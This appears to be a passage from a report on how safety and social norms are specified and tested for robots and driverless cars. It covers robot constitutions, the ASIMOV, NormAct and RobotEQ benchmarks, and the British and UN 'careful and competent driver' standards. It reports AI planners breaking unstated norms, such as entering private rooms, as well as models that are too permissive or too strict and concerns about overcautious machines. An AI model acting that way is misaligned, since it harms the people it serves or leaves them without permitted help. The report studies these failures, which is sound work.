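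Calinescu and colleagues also treat cancellation as a legitimate result. If the people writing the rules cannot agree on them, or the robot cannot acquire an ability that the rules require, the project should stop. Few of the standards and laws for cars and robot arms contain such a plain instruction to developers.

The tool can only detect problems in situations that somebody has thought of. It found the problem with the unconscious person only because somebody had specified that ALMI must be able to help such a person. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. The choice of reviewers also matters. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), outside experts reviewed the rules for another care robot, and one of them proposed splitting a rule about greetings in two to give the user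 more say. But the reviewers were academics who worked on logic, software and the ethics of autonomous systems, and a patient might have raised different objections.

### Constitutions for robots

When asked in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a machine, roboticists replied that nobody could program laws written in English. Language models have since made it possible to try. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers place in the model's prompt, before the task.

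In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used software to write the rules. They started with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, proposed a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for each new picture. For each context, it wrote instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences, and rules to prevent the bad ones. The context matters because a robot butler clearing the table would be wrong to pick up a chainsaw, though a demolition robot may be right to. The researchers assembled the rules into constitutions of different lengths.

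The same process produced most of the ASIMOV benchmark. In a typical question, a young child is watching a recycling robot, and the task is to judge whether the instruction to ignore the child and crush the rubbish is undesirable. Other questions, such as one about a school caretaker who leaves a wet floor without a warning sign, come from hospital injury reports. The full collection has almost 3 million instructions, most of them for training. The test set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

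With the best generated constitution, the model's answers matched human judgement 84.3% of the time, better than with no constitution or with one written by people. The researchers also used software to amend rules that led to poor answers, which raised agreement under one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6% and tended to make the rules more general. In the 84.3% figure, refusing a harmless request counts the same as approving a dangerous one, although only the second can injure somebody.

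Models from one company generated most of the scenes, rules and answers, so they may share blind spots. Sermanet and colleagues collected a smaller set of questions by hand partly for this reason.

A short constitution, such as an instruction to do what is best for humanity, leaves almost everything to the model's training. A long one is more specific but harder for people to review. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for all robots, because rules need adapting to different laws and cultures. They value constitutions because people can read and edit them, which is also true of SLEEC rules. But no solver can prove that two of a constitution's principles, written in ordinary English, never conflict, because their meaning depends on how the model interprets them each time it applies them.

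### From judging a scene to controlling a robot

A model can recognise a bad instruction in a quiz and still do something unsafe when it controls a robot. Later versions of ASIMOV come closer to testing robot control. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents version 2.0, which has text questions based on injury reports, video of developing dangers, and images with constraints for a particular robot body, such as a limit on force or reach. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model tested broke at least 30% of these constraints, including the 2025 models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In *ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) report that models trained to reason about the constraints did better.

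The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, dates from July 2026 and tests models that direct a robot's actions. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that violate the robot's limits, triggering a protective stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails, withholding tasks that the robot's movement software is unlikely to manage, and asking people for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. None of the four concerns manners as such, so a robot that passes all of them could still enter a room where someone is getting dressed.

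Google released this test together with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and hands the movements to other software. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it continue once the area is clear, and that it beats its predecessor and other leading models on two safety tests. These results come from Google's own evaluation of its model.

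In a test of locating events in video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, ER 2 was off by 0.96 s on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.5 m in that time, more than the 1.40 m gap calculated earlier for a robot arm. The test doesn't measure how fast a robot stops, but it suggests that such a model should supplement distance sensors and force limits rather than replace them. Google DeepMind (2026) likewise describes its approach as combining traditional physical safety measures with safeguards for AI.

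### Law as a limit on the planner

A third approach keeps the rules in logic and applies them to each movement the robot considers. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated arm that pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube has to reach the cell opposite its starting point, but the direct route goes through the centre, which is off limits.

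The researchers wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that it deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a weaker one, much like an "unless" clause. The main rules are:

- The cube must not enter the centre cell.
- A green sign permits it to enter, and this overrides the ban.
- A yellow sign requires the cube to visit a yellow cell first. The sign then turns green, or red if the cube has already crossed the centre, and a red sign freezes the arm.
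- A cube that is in the centre illegally must move to the nearest legal cell.

The last rule deals with something designers easily forget, namely what the machine should do after it has broken a rule.

The planner uses a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of an action. Before each push, the planner builds a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long. The world model predicts the outcome of every push in the tree, and a small additional network (a probe) reads the cube's position from that prediction. If the position is illegal, the software flags the push. The arm carries out the first push of the chosen plan, and then the process repeats.

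Waldner and colleagues compared three ways of using the flags. One planner ignores them, and one discards every flagged push. The third adds up a cost for each plan,

cost = J + λ·n

where J is the cube's remaining distance from the goal, n the number of flagged pushes, and λ a penalty of 6.7 cm, half the width of a cell. This planner breaks a rule only when doing so brings the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to the goal.

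In 400 runs each, the planner that ignored the law reached the goal 99.8% of the time. The planner that discarded flagged pushes obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the first, but reached the goal in only 66.2% because each violation turned the sign red and stopped the arm. The planner with the penalty reached the goal in 95.8% of runs and kept the cube out of the centre in 44.8%.

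The planner discards illegal pushes but still broke the law in about a third of its runs, usually because the cube's predicted position was wrong rather than because the logic failed. The prediction was off by 3.1 cm on average, and in the worst 1% of pushes by 19 cm or more, which is wider than a cell. Given the cube's true position, the planner obeyed the law in 93% of runs. Adding a 4 cm margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7% and also increased the success rate. The position errors also led to false reports of violations. Of the 129 times the software ordered the cube out of the centre, the cube was somewhere else 68 times.

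The word "enter" was ambiguous here, as it was at the stop line. It could refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of the cube, and it could apply throughout the movement or only where the cube comes to rest. Depending on the reading, the same 400 runs were 65.5% or 97.8% compliant. Waldner and colleagues discovered how many readings there were only when they built the simulation, and they recommend that each rule include the measurement its drafters intended.

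In another experiment, the law changed during the run. At the third step, a new rule required the cube to return to its starting cell, and the sign switched to white. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had a valid permission that the change cancelled. By the next step, 114 of the 152 cubes were back in a legal cell, and in 82.3% of all runs the cube returned to its start. Similarly, a household robot that is standing in a bedroom when told the room is now private needs a rule for leaving as well as a ban on entering.

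A logical decision took 16.6 milliseconds, fast enough for many uses, but planning each push took 12.5 seconds. A robot in a kitchen could not plan for that long whenever somebody moved. The experiment also used only one cube, which could not rotate, and its norms covered only where the cube may go. To follow a norm against interrupting, the robot would need a probe that recognises a conversation and detects when it has paused.

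### Norms that nobody states

SLEEC rules, constitutions and legal constraints all depend on somebody stating the norm. A person who asks a robot to fetch a cup rarely adds that it shouldn't take one from a neighbour's desk. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such norms on their own, using 550 simulated scenes in which the robot can reach its goal either properly or improperly. For instance, a robot can cross a road by using the crossing or by walking straight over.

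The scenes cover five kinds of norm and eleven types of task. Public rules include crossing roads and waiting in queues. Etiquette covers not interrupting, giving way, and approaching people before talking to them. Resource responsibility covers turning off taps, returning shared objects and washing used dishes. Privacy and ownership concern private rooms and other people's belongings. The only norm about social relationships is giving priority to an elderly person.

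Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, planned the robot's actions from a first-person picture. Without any hint about norms, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, almost half, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. The effect was largest for private rooms, where compliance rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. The models could evidently plan a polite route but seldom did so unprompted. Even with the exact rule, they reached the goal and followed the norm in only 50.6% of trials. In some of the other trials, they followed the norm but gave up on the task, or completed the task but broke the norm.

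Zhao and colleagues then compared six kinds of information with one model, Gemini 3 Pro:

| Information about norms | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad category | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint that a small vision model wrote | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
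| A person's description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Retrieved norms barely helped, although the database had about 150,000 entries. A description of the relevant objects and people that mentioned no norm worked almost as well as the rule itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble noticing what matters in a scene than knowing the norms. This is probably right, but the comparison favours the description, because the person who wrote it knew which norm applied and their choice of facts was a strong hint. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant.

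*RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement instead of action. It has 2,035 scenes, of which 223 are real photographs and the rest are computer-generated. Given a scene, a model judges whether a proposed behaviour is proper, or chooses a suitable place or path for the robot. On the questions about behaviour, people scored 89.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives proper and improper behaviour equal weight. The best of some thirty models, GPT-5.5, scored 73.9. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly below the older Opus 4.6.

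GPT-5.5 was sometimes too permissive and sometimes too strict. It approved of a pharmacy robot sternly ordering a child away from dangerous drugs, where the human judges wanted a gentler approach. It also judged it improper for a housekeeping robot to step outside and close the door when a man was changing his clothes with the bedroom door open.

Retrieved rules helped the weaker models in RobotEQ. When given documents on human-robot interaction and personal space, Doubao, an inexpensive model, improved its score from 60.3 to 69.2, while the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. This fits the NormAct result for Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest models seem to have learned most of the written norms already, so supplying them adds little.

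GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 71 in RobotEQ when asked whether a behaviour was proper, but in NormAct they were in the group that followed only a quarter of the norms when nobody mentioned them. The scores measure different things, and guessing alone would earn about 50 in RobotEQ. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat a good score on described scenes, including the 84.3% for robot constitutions, as evidence of how a robot will act. Asking a model whether a behaviour is proper prompts it to look for a norm, while a robot on an errand has to do so without a reminder.

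A standing constitution might supply the reminder. When NormAct gave models the broad category that fitted each scene, compliance rose from 24.7% to 43.9%. A few lines about privacy, ownership and courtesy in every prompt could therefore help, and would be easy to add. But a constitution would have to list every category at once, which may work less well.

### Whose norms, and in whose home?

All the annotators for RobotEQ had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked cultural diversity. Opinions differed even within this group. On the generated scenes, human judges agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 81% of the time, so a robot that always matched the majority would still act against some people's wishes. Zhao and colleagues point out that NormAct's norms are not universal either. A guest who washes the dishes is polite in some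 homes but would embarrass the host in others.

Some differences between cultures are easy to program. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Toyota's Woven City in Japan. When it meets somebody in a corridor, it moves to the left, the customary side there, and a version for another country could move to the right. In trials with ten people, participants felt the robot was uncomfortably close if it moved over at 6 m, and some found the movement confusing at 10 m, so the team chose 8 m. This expressed an unspoken norm as a number, at least for a slow robot in a straight corridor. In the main study, 42 people rated moving over at this distance safer, smoother and more polite than slowing down, stopping or swerving at close range.

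At blind corners, the same participants did not significantly prefer any one behaviour over the others, so the developers had no shared norm to write down. They could choose one behaviour for everybody or let residents choose.

Developers could also infer unspoken norms from what people do. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 rounds of a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and another a car, and each tries to cross first without a collision. In successful pairs, the players made it clear early who would go first, one claimed priority while the other yielded, and both respected whoever had the advantage. Language models coordinated poorly with recorded human players until the researchers added these principles to the models' prompts. A smaller model trained on the principles then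 played live against people, and its games scored 43% higher than games between two people.

The game also shows the danger of copying what people do. The pedestrian lost more points in a collision than the car did, and the car tended to go first even when neither side had a head start. An automated car that learned this norm would go first because the pedestrian has more to lose. Many traffic codes are meant to do the opposite, so somebody has to decide which customs machines should copy.

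Simulated scenes can predict some failures in homes. A planner that respects private rooms in fewer than one in a hundred clear, simulated scenes is unlikely to do better in a cluttered hallway. A high score is much weaker evidence that a planner will succeed in a home, because NormAct leaves out sensor noise, the details of movement and relationships that develop over time. Fang and colleagues found that models trained on their generated images also did well on real photographs, but fisheye distortion lowered the scores of nearly all the models they tested. In the cube experiment, perception errors alone lowered compliance by 28 percentage points.

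Homes also have norms that no general test covers. One resident may want the robot to come in and wake her, while another wants it to stay out until noon, and both may change their minds after an illness or a quarrel. Calinescu and colleagues note that such preferences may remain unknown until the robot is in use, and that updating its rules without losing the guarantees from earlier checks is an unsolved problem. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (2026), household robots are still far from ready for the home. If so, there is time to test them in occupied homes for weeks at a stretch, with residents who can change the rules and report when the robot breaks them.

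## Careful and competent: the British and United Nations standard

Household robots and drivers are both subject to norms that nobody has written down in full. Courts deal with this by comparing what a person did with what a sensible person would have done in the same position. In British criminal law, someone drives carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. A court can make this comparison without a list of manoeuvres because it is judging a human being afterwards, knowing what happened. A regulator approving a driverless car has to apply the same test in advance, to a machine that sees and reacts differently from any human driver.

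### The Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes this comparison part of the law of Great Britain. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) describes three stages of control. Type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards. Authorisation then determines whether it can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. Once the vehicle is in use, regulators monitor it and can impose sanctions, and independent investigators can examine incidents.

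Authorisation depends on the "self-driving test" in section 1 of the Act. A vehicle passes if somebody designed or adapted it to travel autonomously by means of a particular feature, and if it can do so safely and legally. The Act leaves the meaning of "safely" to a statement of safety principles, which the Secretary of State for Transport must write and then have "particular regard" to when deciding. The principles must serve two aims:

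- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Road safety in Great Britain will be better with these vehicles than without them.

A fleet could achieve one aim and miss the other. Suppose that automated taxis drive as safely as careful people and injure 20% fewer people per mile than the cars they replace, but are so cheap that people travel 50% further. Total injuries then rise by 20%. Conversely, a machine that drives less safely than a careful person could still make the roads safer if it mainly replaced drunk drivers. Section 38 requires the minister to assess the fleet's performance every year, and the published report must cover both aims.

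### Ten principles and a side road

The draft statement has ten principles, which fall into five groups:

- **Skill:** keep control of the vehicle, anticipate and respond to hazards, and adapt to road and weather conditions.
- **Rules:** follow traffic law and the Highway Code.
- **Other people:** behave predictably, and interact safely with all road users and with emergency services.
- **The machine's limits:** drive autonomously only within the limits of the design, and suit the territory.
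- **Results:** improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

Most of the principles on skill, rules and other people reflect how the public and industry described careful and competent driving when the department asked them. The two principles on the machine's limits have no close equivalent for human drivers, whose licences don't confine them to particular streets or weather.

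The tenth principle, on territory, comes closest to defining the careful and competent driver. Under it, any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and circumstances, and should represent unimpaired, undistracted British drivers who follow the rules. The rest of the draft contains no numbers. For example, it calls for "safe margins" in bad weather but gives no distance.

Two of the principles can conflict at an ordinary side road. The Highway Code advises drivers turning into a side road to give way to anyone waiting to cross it. Suppose few drivers on a certain street do so. An automated car slows to turn left, with a pedestrian waiting at the corner and another car close behind. The principle on rules covers the whole Code, including its advice, so the automated car should stop. But the pedestrian and the driver behind both expect it to keep going. If "predictable"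 means doing what people nearby expect, the car should turn without stopping.

The draft describes behaviour as predictable when other road users understand it and the vehicle clearly signals what it will do. This can also be read to mean that a car is predictable if it always follows the Code and brakes early and gently enough for the driver behind to anticipate the stop. On that reading the conflict mostly disappears, but only after people can tell which cars are automated and have learned that those cars stop for pedestrians.

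Japan has proposed a marker lamp to identify self-driving cars. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues papers on vehicle regulation, reports that about 70% of respondents to surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany wanted some outward sign that a car is driving itself. But under the proposal, the lamp goes off while the indicator on the same side is flashing, as it would be during a turn.

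The draft doesn't rank its principles, so an assessor has to choose between the readings. The principle on interacting safely with all road users includes consideration towards pedestrians, which favours stopping, but the minister isn't instructed to decide by counting the principles on each side. A rulebook like nuTonomy's would require the developers to state an order of priority.

### Three possible standards

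The Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. They consulted the public on three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

In an example from the RSS paper, a pedestrian waits at a red light and then steps out too close for the car to stop. Under a standard based on fault, the car would not be to blame. Under the competent and careful standard, an assessor could ask whether a competent and careful driver would have noticed that the pedestrian seemed drunk and would have slowed down. Comparison with the average driver can't be used to judge a single incident, because it concerns the total harm a fleet does. It is also a low standard, since the average includes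 people who drive drunk or look at their phones.

The Department for Transport reported that all respondents agreed automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. The joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales also records the view that all three standards were too low. The Commissions recommended that the law require the minister to publish a standard.

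The previous government proposed "competent and careful" as the standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. The opponents seem to have had different objections. Several respondents asked for a higher standard, while others doubted that machines could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not represent public opinion.

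The department later commissioned six public workshops, where support for the standard was moderate. Participants accepted it more readily once they understood that it requires better than average driving, though they often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

### Behaviours instead of a number

One respondent to a call for evidence in 2025, and one workshop participant, suggested a numerical target. A vehicle might have to cause a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or perform as well as the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport gives three main reasons for not setting one:

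- **Too little data:** Britain has no self-driving vehicles in use at scale, and its trials are too small to give statistically significant results.
- **Uneven baselines:** safety differs between types of road, local data are thin, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions.
- **Late results:** collision figures arrive after the vehicles are on the road, but the minister must decide beforehand.

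The shortage of data will ease as fleets grow, and better records would help with the baselines. The delay is a problem for any standard based on outcomes. But both aims of the Act are outcomes, and the annual report has to assess them, so the government has largely postponed choosing a baseline rather than avoided it.

The department wants to judge a vehicle's behaviour when deciding whether to authorise it. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. Driving tests for people work in roughly the same way, but an examiner can assume a lot about a human learner, such as that one who stops for an adult will also stop for a child in a dinosaur costume. A machine could perform well on the same drive and still fail elsewhere in a way no learner would. Assessors will therefore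 need to see it in many more situations than they would a person, and the department expects evidence from simulation and test tracks as well as roads.

Officials have begun to turn "careful and competent" into assessments. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval authority have adapted the assessment framework for driving examiners to automated vehicles, at first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch approval authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane keeping, uses the standard of a person skilled enough to begin training as a driving examiner. One workshop participant suggested the advanced driving exam. A car might meet one of these benchmarks and fail another, although all of them describe a careful and competent driver.

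### Whether the bar is too low

A number of respondents to the 2025 call for evidence objected that equivalence with a human is too modest for machines with these capabilities. The stopping formula shows what is at stake. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s²:

| Who is driving | Speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, on TRL's estimate | 30 mph | 1.5 s | 32.9 m | hits at 30 mph |
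| Alert driver, on the Highway Code's figure | 30 mph | 0.67 s | 21.8 m | hits at about 11 mph |
| Machine, on Schoettle's estimate | 30 mph | 0.5 s | 19.5 m | just stops |
| Machine, on an optimistic estimate | 30 mph | 0.2 s | 15.5 m | stops |
| Alert driver who has already slowed | 20 mph | 0.67 s | 11.7 m | stops |

A machine that took 0.67 s to react would hit the pedestrian at about 11 mph and still match the alert driver. If the standard requires only that the machine match that driver, the machine's developers have no duty to use the faster reactions that would have let it stop.

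However, a driver who had slowed to 20 mph, perhaps because of parked cars, would have stopped in a shorter distance than any of the machines. Careful driving includes choosing a speed, so a machine may need more than fast reflexes to match a careful driver. Assessors can judge this only if they look at how the car approached the danger as well as how hard it braked.

The Department for Transport defends the standard on other grounds, pointing out that a careful and competent driver is already better than average and that nobody has defined a higher one. Many of the behaviours that respondents listed for a higher standard were ones they also listed for this one. The department also argues that a stricter British rule would add to the international requirements and slow down authorisation, which would delay the safety benefits. One respondent feared that overcautious machines would provoke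 human drivers to drive aggressively.

The lack of a definition is a weak argument, since the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The argument about delay is stronger if the machines are safer than the people they replace. The department cites crash statistics from Waymo, a robotaxi operator, which suggest that they can be, though the figures cover only one company on American roads. But if machines already drive much more safely than people, a standard they exceed gives their makers little reason to improve them.

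Some safety specialists want more than equivalence. In comments on a draft European Union act, the European Transport Safety Council said that acceptance criteria should require more safety than is currently achieved in the same service or area. Koopman and Widen argue that no single comparison of overall risk is enough. They want automated vehicles to satisfy several criteria, including no transfer of risk to vulnerable people and no negligent driving. The draft principle on results partly addresses this, because it would count against a fleet that protected its passengers well but hit more cyclists than human drivers do.

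A stricter standard would compare the machine with a careful driver who had its sensors and reaction time. That driver would stop for the pedestrian 20 m ahead. But no such driver exists, so developers and regulators would have to agree on how one would drive.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, with a summary of responses and a government reply to follow. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent", although the Act's wording would also allow a higher one.

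### Regulation No. 185

The international rules that Britain wants to match come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. In June 2026 it adopted two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), members of the 1998 agreement are expected to bring all or part of a regulation into national law, or explain in writing why they can't.

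UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules were expected to come into force in about a month. But under the formal notice on Regulation No. 185 from the United Nations (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The text counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It then takes effect immediately, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

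Countries are likely to apply the global regulation differently. China's representative said the country's national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The US road safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

The two texts cover systems that let the driver look away but may ask them to take over, as well as vehicles that need no driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. They rely less on fixed tests with a pass mark than on four duties for the manufacturer:

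- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product
- present a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence
- show that its test methods, including simulations, are credible
- monitor the vehicles in use and report on their safety

On the street with parked vans, a manufacturer might claim that its car protects children who run out as well as a competent and careful driver would. It might argue that the car slows beside the vans and detects a child within a certain time. The evidence could include simulations, track tests with dummies and recordings from real streets. The authority has to judge whether the evidence supports the argument, and whether the argument supports the claim.

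Much of the evidence here comes from simulations, because nobody can stage thousands of near misses with real children. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the car at 7 m/s² but the real ones manage only 6.3. From 30 mph, with a reaction time of 0.2 s, the real car needs 17.0 m to stop instead of 15.5 m. In every simulated run where the car stopped with less than 1.5 m to spare, the real car would have hit the child.

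An audit of the management system examines the company rather than the car, including its safety policy, organisation and staff involvement in safety. The guidance on these audits has been under negotiation. GlobalAutoRegs describes proposals from July 2026 that would focus on whether training plans exist, whereas the earlier wording expected companies to actively develop competence. Similarly, "effective communication channels" would become "communication channels". The existence of a plan or channel is easier to check, but a company with a training plan can still have badly trained staff.

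Reports from vehicles in use could partly address the British complaint that crash figures come too late. The European Commission has tested warning signs that appear before anybody is hurt, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near crashes. For the distance to the vehicle ahead, it reports an area under the curve of 0.883, which means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

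Because crashes are rare, most alarms from such a measure would still be false. Suppose that one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, and that an alarm catches 80% of crashes but goes off in 20% of normal stretches. Out of 100,000 stretches, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags about 20,000. The measure is therefore less useful for judging one car than for noticing that a whole fleet has started to follow too closely after a software update.

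### Each manufacturer chooses its driver

The UN regulation requires, "as a general concept", that an automated driving system be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". The British phrase is "careful and competent", but the Department for Transport treats the two as the same standard.

Guidance on the clause leaves manufacturers to decide how to apply it. In May 2026 Britain proposed that each manufacturer explain how it determines what a careful and competent driver would achieve, taking national differences into account. A later version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows a manufacturer to use a reference driver model, a set of behaviours or a combination, with no approach presumed better. Under this version, data about human drivers should also be selected and interpreted with care. The working party on automated vehicles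 sent the full guidance document to the World Forum for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

This freedom makes sense because a motorway lorry and a city taxi face different dangers, so a method that suits one may not suit the other. Regulators would also be rash to impose a single model of human driving before they know which is best.

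The drawback is that approvals become hard to compare. Suppose three manufacturers seek approval for cars that may meet the pedestrian 20 m ahead. One compares its car with a driver who reacts in 0.67 s, so the car must slow to about 11 mph before impact. Another assumes a reaction time of 1.5 s. That driver hits the pedestrian at 30 mph, so a car that brakes even slightly before impact does better. The third uses a list of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, and never calculates an impact speed. All three could claim that their cars match a competent and careful driver.

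A thorough authority would question the 1.5 s, which is hard to reconcile with an attentive driver. A less thorough one might accept it, and other members of the 1958 agreement would normally recognise the resulting approval. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. The receiving country therefore depends on another country's judgement about a driver that the manufacturer defined. It could at least see what it was accepting if every approval included the manufacturer's assumptions about reaction time, braking and speed on approach.

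### What an approval would show

Few human drivers are ever examined as closely as a company and its car are in a good assessment. Afterwards, an authority could conclude that the company manages safety in an organised way and that its evidence supports its claims. For the street with the vans, the authority could conclude that the car slows down and stops at least as well as the driver the manufacturer described, in the situations that were simulated or tested.

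The authority could not conclude that two approved cars are equally safe, or predict how many people either will injure. It also could not be sure that it had checked everything the regulation requires. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. An authority that worked only through the assessment section could therefore miss a requirement.

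Behaviour in untested situations is hardest to predict for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has warned that their reasoning is hard to inspect and their behaviour hard to reproduce, which also complicates accident investigations. If a manufacturer can show that such a car slowed beside a thousand parked vans, but not why, the authority has less reason to expect it to slow beside a parked horsebox.

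A second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029, will cover these systems, remote assistance and the stable state that the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition" rather than a minimal one. In July 2026 experts removed passages about the choice of stopping place from a proposed addition to the guidance, and postponed the case of a car that stops and contributes to a collision before it moves again. For now, an authority can check that a car in difficulty comes to a stop, but it has little agreed guidance for judging whether the car stopped in a sensible place.

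## Showing safe driving by simulation, staged tests and miles driven

Crash figures come too late to inform the decision to release a driverless car, so developers also use simulations and staged tests as evidence of safety. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published more of this evidence than any other operator. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Much of the evidence comes from Waymo itself, including the mileage that most of the comparisons depend on.

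### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Three years later Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they do no worse. If the true death rate per mile is λ, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

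For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, n must be so large that a fleet with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

n = −ln 0.05 / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover this distance. A single death on the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for harder questions and for commoner events:

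| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars are 20% better and allows an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they were only 5% better, showing a difference in death rates would take 215 billion miles. Test driving before release can therefore reveal something about injuries, but almost nothing about deaths. The RSS paper also points out that new software restarts the count of miles. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and scenario tests, and warned that some uncertainty would remain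 even then.

### Replaying crashes

One alternative is to take crashes that people have had and test what the machine would have done. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

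The 82% is a better measure of skill in an emergency than the 100%. Many fatal crashes start with somebody speeding, running a red light or driving drunk, and software avoids starting these crashes just by obeying the lights and the speed limit.

Investigators can check a crash reconstruction against skid marks, damage and the places where the vehicles came to rest, but they have to assume how the other driver would have reacted to a different car. The simplest assumption is that everyone else moves as they did originally. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² from 30 mph where the original driver did not brake, and another car is following 15 m behind at the same speed. If the following car does not slow down, it hits the simulated one about 2.1 s later, although a real driver would probably have braked. Engineers can instead give the follower a model of human reactions, but then the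 result depends on how alert they make the modelled driver.

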